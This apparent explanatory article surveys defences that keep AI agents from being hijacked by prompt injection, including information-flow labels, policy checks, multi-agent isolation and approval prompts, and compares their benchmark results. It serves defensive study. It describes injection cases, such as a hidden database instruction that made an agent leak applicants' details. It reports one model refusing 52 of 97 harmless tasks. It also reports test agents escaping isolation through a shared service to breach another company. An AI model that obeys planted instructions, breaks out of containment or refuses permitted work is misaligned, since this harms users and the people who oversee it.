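Some tasks require the agent to know what an email says. Suppose a user wants any meeting request in the latest emails added to the calendar. FIDES can have the isolated model check for a request and accept only yes or no as the answer. That answer is one bit, too little to contain an instruction. If it is yes, the isolated model extracts the date and the guests into a variable, which the agent passes to the calendar tool. An attacker could add a false meeting to the calendar but couldn't make the agent send a file. Costa and colleagues did not use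 these restricted answers in the AgentDojo tests, because few tasks needed them.

The table shows the percentage of AgentDojo tasks solved with GPT-4o without any attacks. The last column gives the number of successful attacks in a separate test, after Costa and colleagues removed cases that the benchmark had scored incorrectly.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
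|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 152 |
| Ordinary, with policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 0 |
| FIDES, without policy checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 21 |
| FIDES, with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 0 |

The policy checks stopped every attack, even for the ordinary agent. Hiding data in variables mainly recovered some of the usefulness the checks had removed, raising the average across the four settings from 42% to 50%. The undefended agent averaged 84%, so FIDES still made the agent much less useful with this model. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, handled the variables better, and in travel it raised the score from 41% to 68%.

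The labels in this test favored FIDES. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted only if AgentDojo contained an attack that used it. A real company doesn't know in advance where attacks will come from, so it would have to mark more data as untrusted, and its agent would probably complete fewer tasks.

Microsoft announced on 20 May 2026, in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, that developers could use FIDES in Agent Framework, its software for building agents. Microsoft also describes prototypes based on GitHub Copilot's command-line tool.

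### Designs from 2026

CaMeL's policies check one tool call at a time, so a plan can run for an hour before a policy blocks its last step. CaMeLoT, the system that Nikolaou and colleagues built, checks the whole plan first. A security team might require its incident specialists to approve before an agent disconnects a computer from the network:

Always( disconnected(computer) ⇒ approved(computer) ).

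The checker follows every path through the program. If a path breaks the rule, the checker reports it to the planner, which can add the missing step. No tool has run by then, so there is nothing to undo. The checker assumes that a loop may run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* presents TACIT, which moves the check into a programming language. The agent writes its actions in Scala, and the compiler rejects any program that could print or send secret data. In 262 trials with two models, no secret reached the agent's output. Without this protection, secrets leaked in 1.5% of one model's trials and 8.4% of the other's.

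Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori on an interpreter whose security properties they proved with the proof checker Lean. A Randori program can declare that it trusts a piece of outside data for a particular purpose, a step called endorsement. With the checks always on, Randori solved about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policies on.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) tests a defence on the assumption that the attacker fully controls the model, and reports no successful data theft in 609 combinations of task and attack. Another defence, Progent, checks tool calls against written rules.

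| Design | Effect on ordinary tasks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| TACIT | Solved 40% to 69%, depending on the model and setting | 1 of 1,926 |
| Randori | Roughly double CaMeL's 37.5% in banking | 2 of 1,296 |
| *Bounded Agents* | 13.9 percentage points fewer | 0 of 609 |
| Progent, as quoted in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* | Fell from 79.4% to 76.3% | Fell from 39.9% to 1.0% |

The tests used different models and attacks, so the rows don't show which design is best. Progent's small penalty is attractive, but its 1.0% attack success rate is an average over a fixed set of attacks. An attacker who can try many variations may succeed more often.

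### Agents that give each other instructions

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents, and protecting each agent separately is not enough. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each with its own copy of CaMeL. A user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. One agent read the applications from a database. A coordinator then had them summarised and asked a third agent to send the summary.

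The coordinator put the summary into its message to the third agent. That agent's planner treated the whole message as a request from its user, so an instruction hidden in the database reached the planner, which added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Each copy of CaMeL had worked as designed, but the tags that marked the summary as untrusted were lost when it moved between agents.

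The repair gives each agent two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter keeps anything from a tool out of the instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents, with 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded with no defence, 0.2% with a separate copy of CaMeL for each agent, and none with the two inputs. The tests used no policies about data, so they measured only whether an attacker could change the agents' plans.

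On another benchmark, with 112 professional tasks, adding CaMeL to each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the drop was 13.4 points. Separating the inputs lowered the success rate by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models.

### Turning a vague request into a policy

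All these defences need somebody to write down what the agent may do, but users make short, loose requests. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a developer who asks an agent to comment on GitLab issue 745 that the work is done. Under least privilege, the agent could only open that issue and write in its comment box. Then the developer asks for a summary of the same issue. The agent needs new permissions, but it has already read text from strangers, and that text may influence which permissions it requests. Erasing the agent's memory first would be safe but would lose the earlier work.

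*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats turning a user's request into a precise security policy as an unsolved problem. A rule against sharing "sensitive" data means different things in different companies, and no formal language defines the word. Existing systems usually have a language model translate the request into a policy and don't check the translation, which puts a model back in the trusted computing base.

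This difficulty affects some policies more than others. A rule that private files may go only to people who can already read them applies to any request, and it would have stopped EchoLeak. CaMeL also partly provides a policy for each task, because its planner writes a program listing the agent's tool calls before reading any outside text. This works only if the tools have clear purposes, such as sending an email. Nobody can write a useful rule about a mouse click without knowing what the button does. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a system that solves this problem for web browsers by checking the messages the browser sends to websites.

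### Labels that spread

When a model combines several texts, nobody can say for certain which of them influenced its answer. A cautious system therefore applies all their restrictions. If documents *x* and *y* have the permitted readers *R(x)* and *R(y)*, then a summary of both has

R(summary) = R(x) ∩ R(y).

Suppose an assistant summarises ten files, and a colleague has an independent 80% chance of being allowed to read each one. The chance that the colleague is allowed to read all ten, and therefore the summary, is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Real permissions overlap more than this, since people in the same team can usually read the same files. But after working for a long time, an agent could still end up with data that it isn't allowed to send to anyone.

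In the FIDES tests, policy checks cut the ordinary agent's score in Slack from 93.3% to 20%, because one untrusted message restricted everything that followed. Hiding data in variables raised the score to 47.6%. The choice of policy also matters. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) applied FIDES's policy to AgentDojo's own agent, which then solved 33.2% of the tasks. The agent solved 62.5% with a policy based on where the data came from, and 83.7% with only AgentDojo's built-in defence.

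Researchers are looking for more precise labels. One idea is to remove a document, run the model again and see whether its answer changes. That takes extra computing, and an attacker might arrange for the change to be small. Endorsement is available now, but each use of it reopens a path for the attacker, and both successful attacks on Randori used such a path.

### False data and hurried approvals

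In those two attacks, the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file with a false request. The agent did what the user asked, based on the information it had. An attack of this kind also succeeded against CaMeL, though such attacks are outside CaMeL's stated scope. Information-flow control can block the payment only by stopping the agent from acting on any untrusted file, which would also block payment of legitimate invoices.

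A company can also compare the account number with those of its known suppliers and telephone the supplier before paying into a new account. This takes time whenever a supplier is new or changes banks, but it helps prevent fraud whether a person or an agent reads the invoice.

Designers often resort to asking the user for approval. Costa and colleagues warn that attackers can talk people into agreeing, so even users who still read the requests may not be safe. *Bounded Agents* shows how much such a system may depend on approvals. Its system solved 13.9 percentage points fewer tasks than an undefended agent when every action that needed approval was refused, and 8.6 points fewer with approvals. But the test simulated the person, so it did not measure whether a busy employee would have noticed a bad request.

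Labels can at least improve the approval requests a system sends its user. Microsoft proposes asking only when an action matters, for example when it would show data to someone who couldn't see it before. The request can also show where untrusted data came from. A user who learns that the recipient's address came from notes anyone could edit has a reason to check it. The user still has to read the request, and when the system asks less often, each careless approval does more harm.

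### Better-trained models

Some developers hope that better training will make this kind of design unnecessary, and the newest models do resist many attacks. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-5.5 withstood all 949 attacks with no defence around it, while Claude Fable 5 let through 1.5% and the older GPT-4.1 let through 36.1%.

Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune. The benchmark's attacks don't adapt to the model, and in a large test, attackers who did adapt succeeded against every leading model included. A perfect score on 949 attacks is also consistent with a true failure rate of 0.4%. At that rate, an attacker who made 500 independent attempts would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

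Fable 5 also refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks. The researchers suspect it did so because it associated the test environment with attacks. If so, AgentDojo is no longer a good guide to how the newest models behave in an office.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that training can greatly reduce the number of successful attacks, but argues against relying on training alone. A company can read a policy and work out what it forbids, and removing a permission never allows something that the policy used to forbid. Retraining a model offers no such assurance. Results with several agents also suggest that containment hinders stronger models less, because they write better programs within its limits. A company that buys a better model therefore has less reason to leave the checks out.

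### Agents that get out

A capable agent may find a flaw in the system meant to contain it. In July 2026, a shared service undid the isolation between AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests, and the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that the isolation was incomplete, and that complete mediation has to cover shared services and indirect routes as well as direct connections.

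This explains the failure well, but it doesn't show that engineers can find every indirect route before a capable agent does. The paper says that such systems are hard to build and test, particularly when they depend on large, general-purpose services. A small service that does one job gives an agent fewer routes to try and is easier to check, but someone has to build and maintain it.
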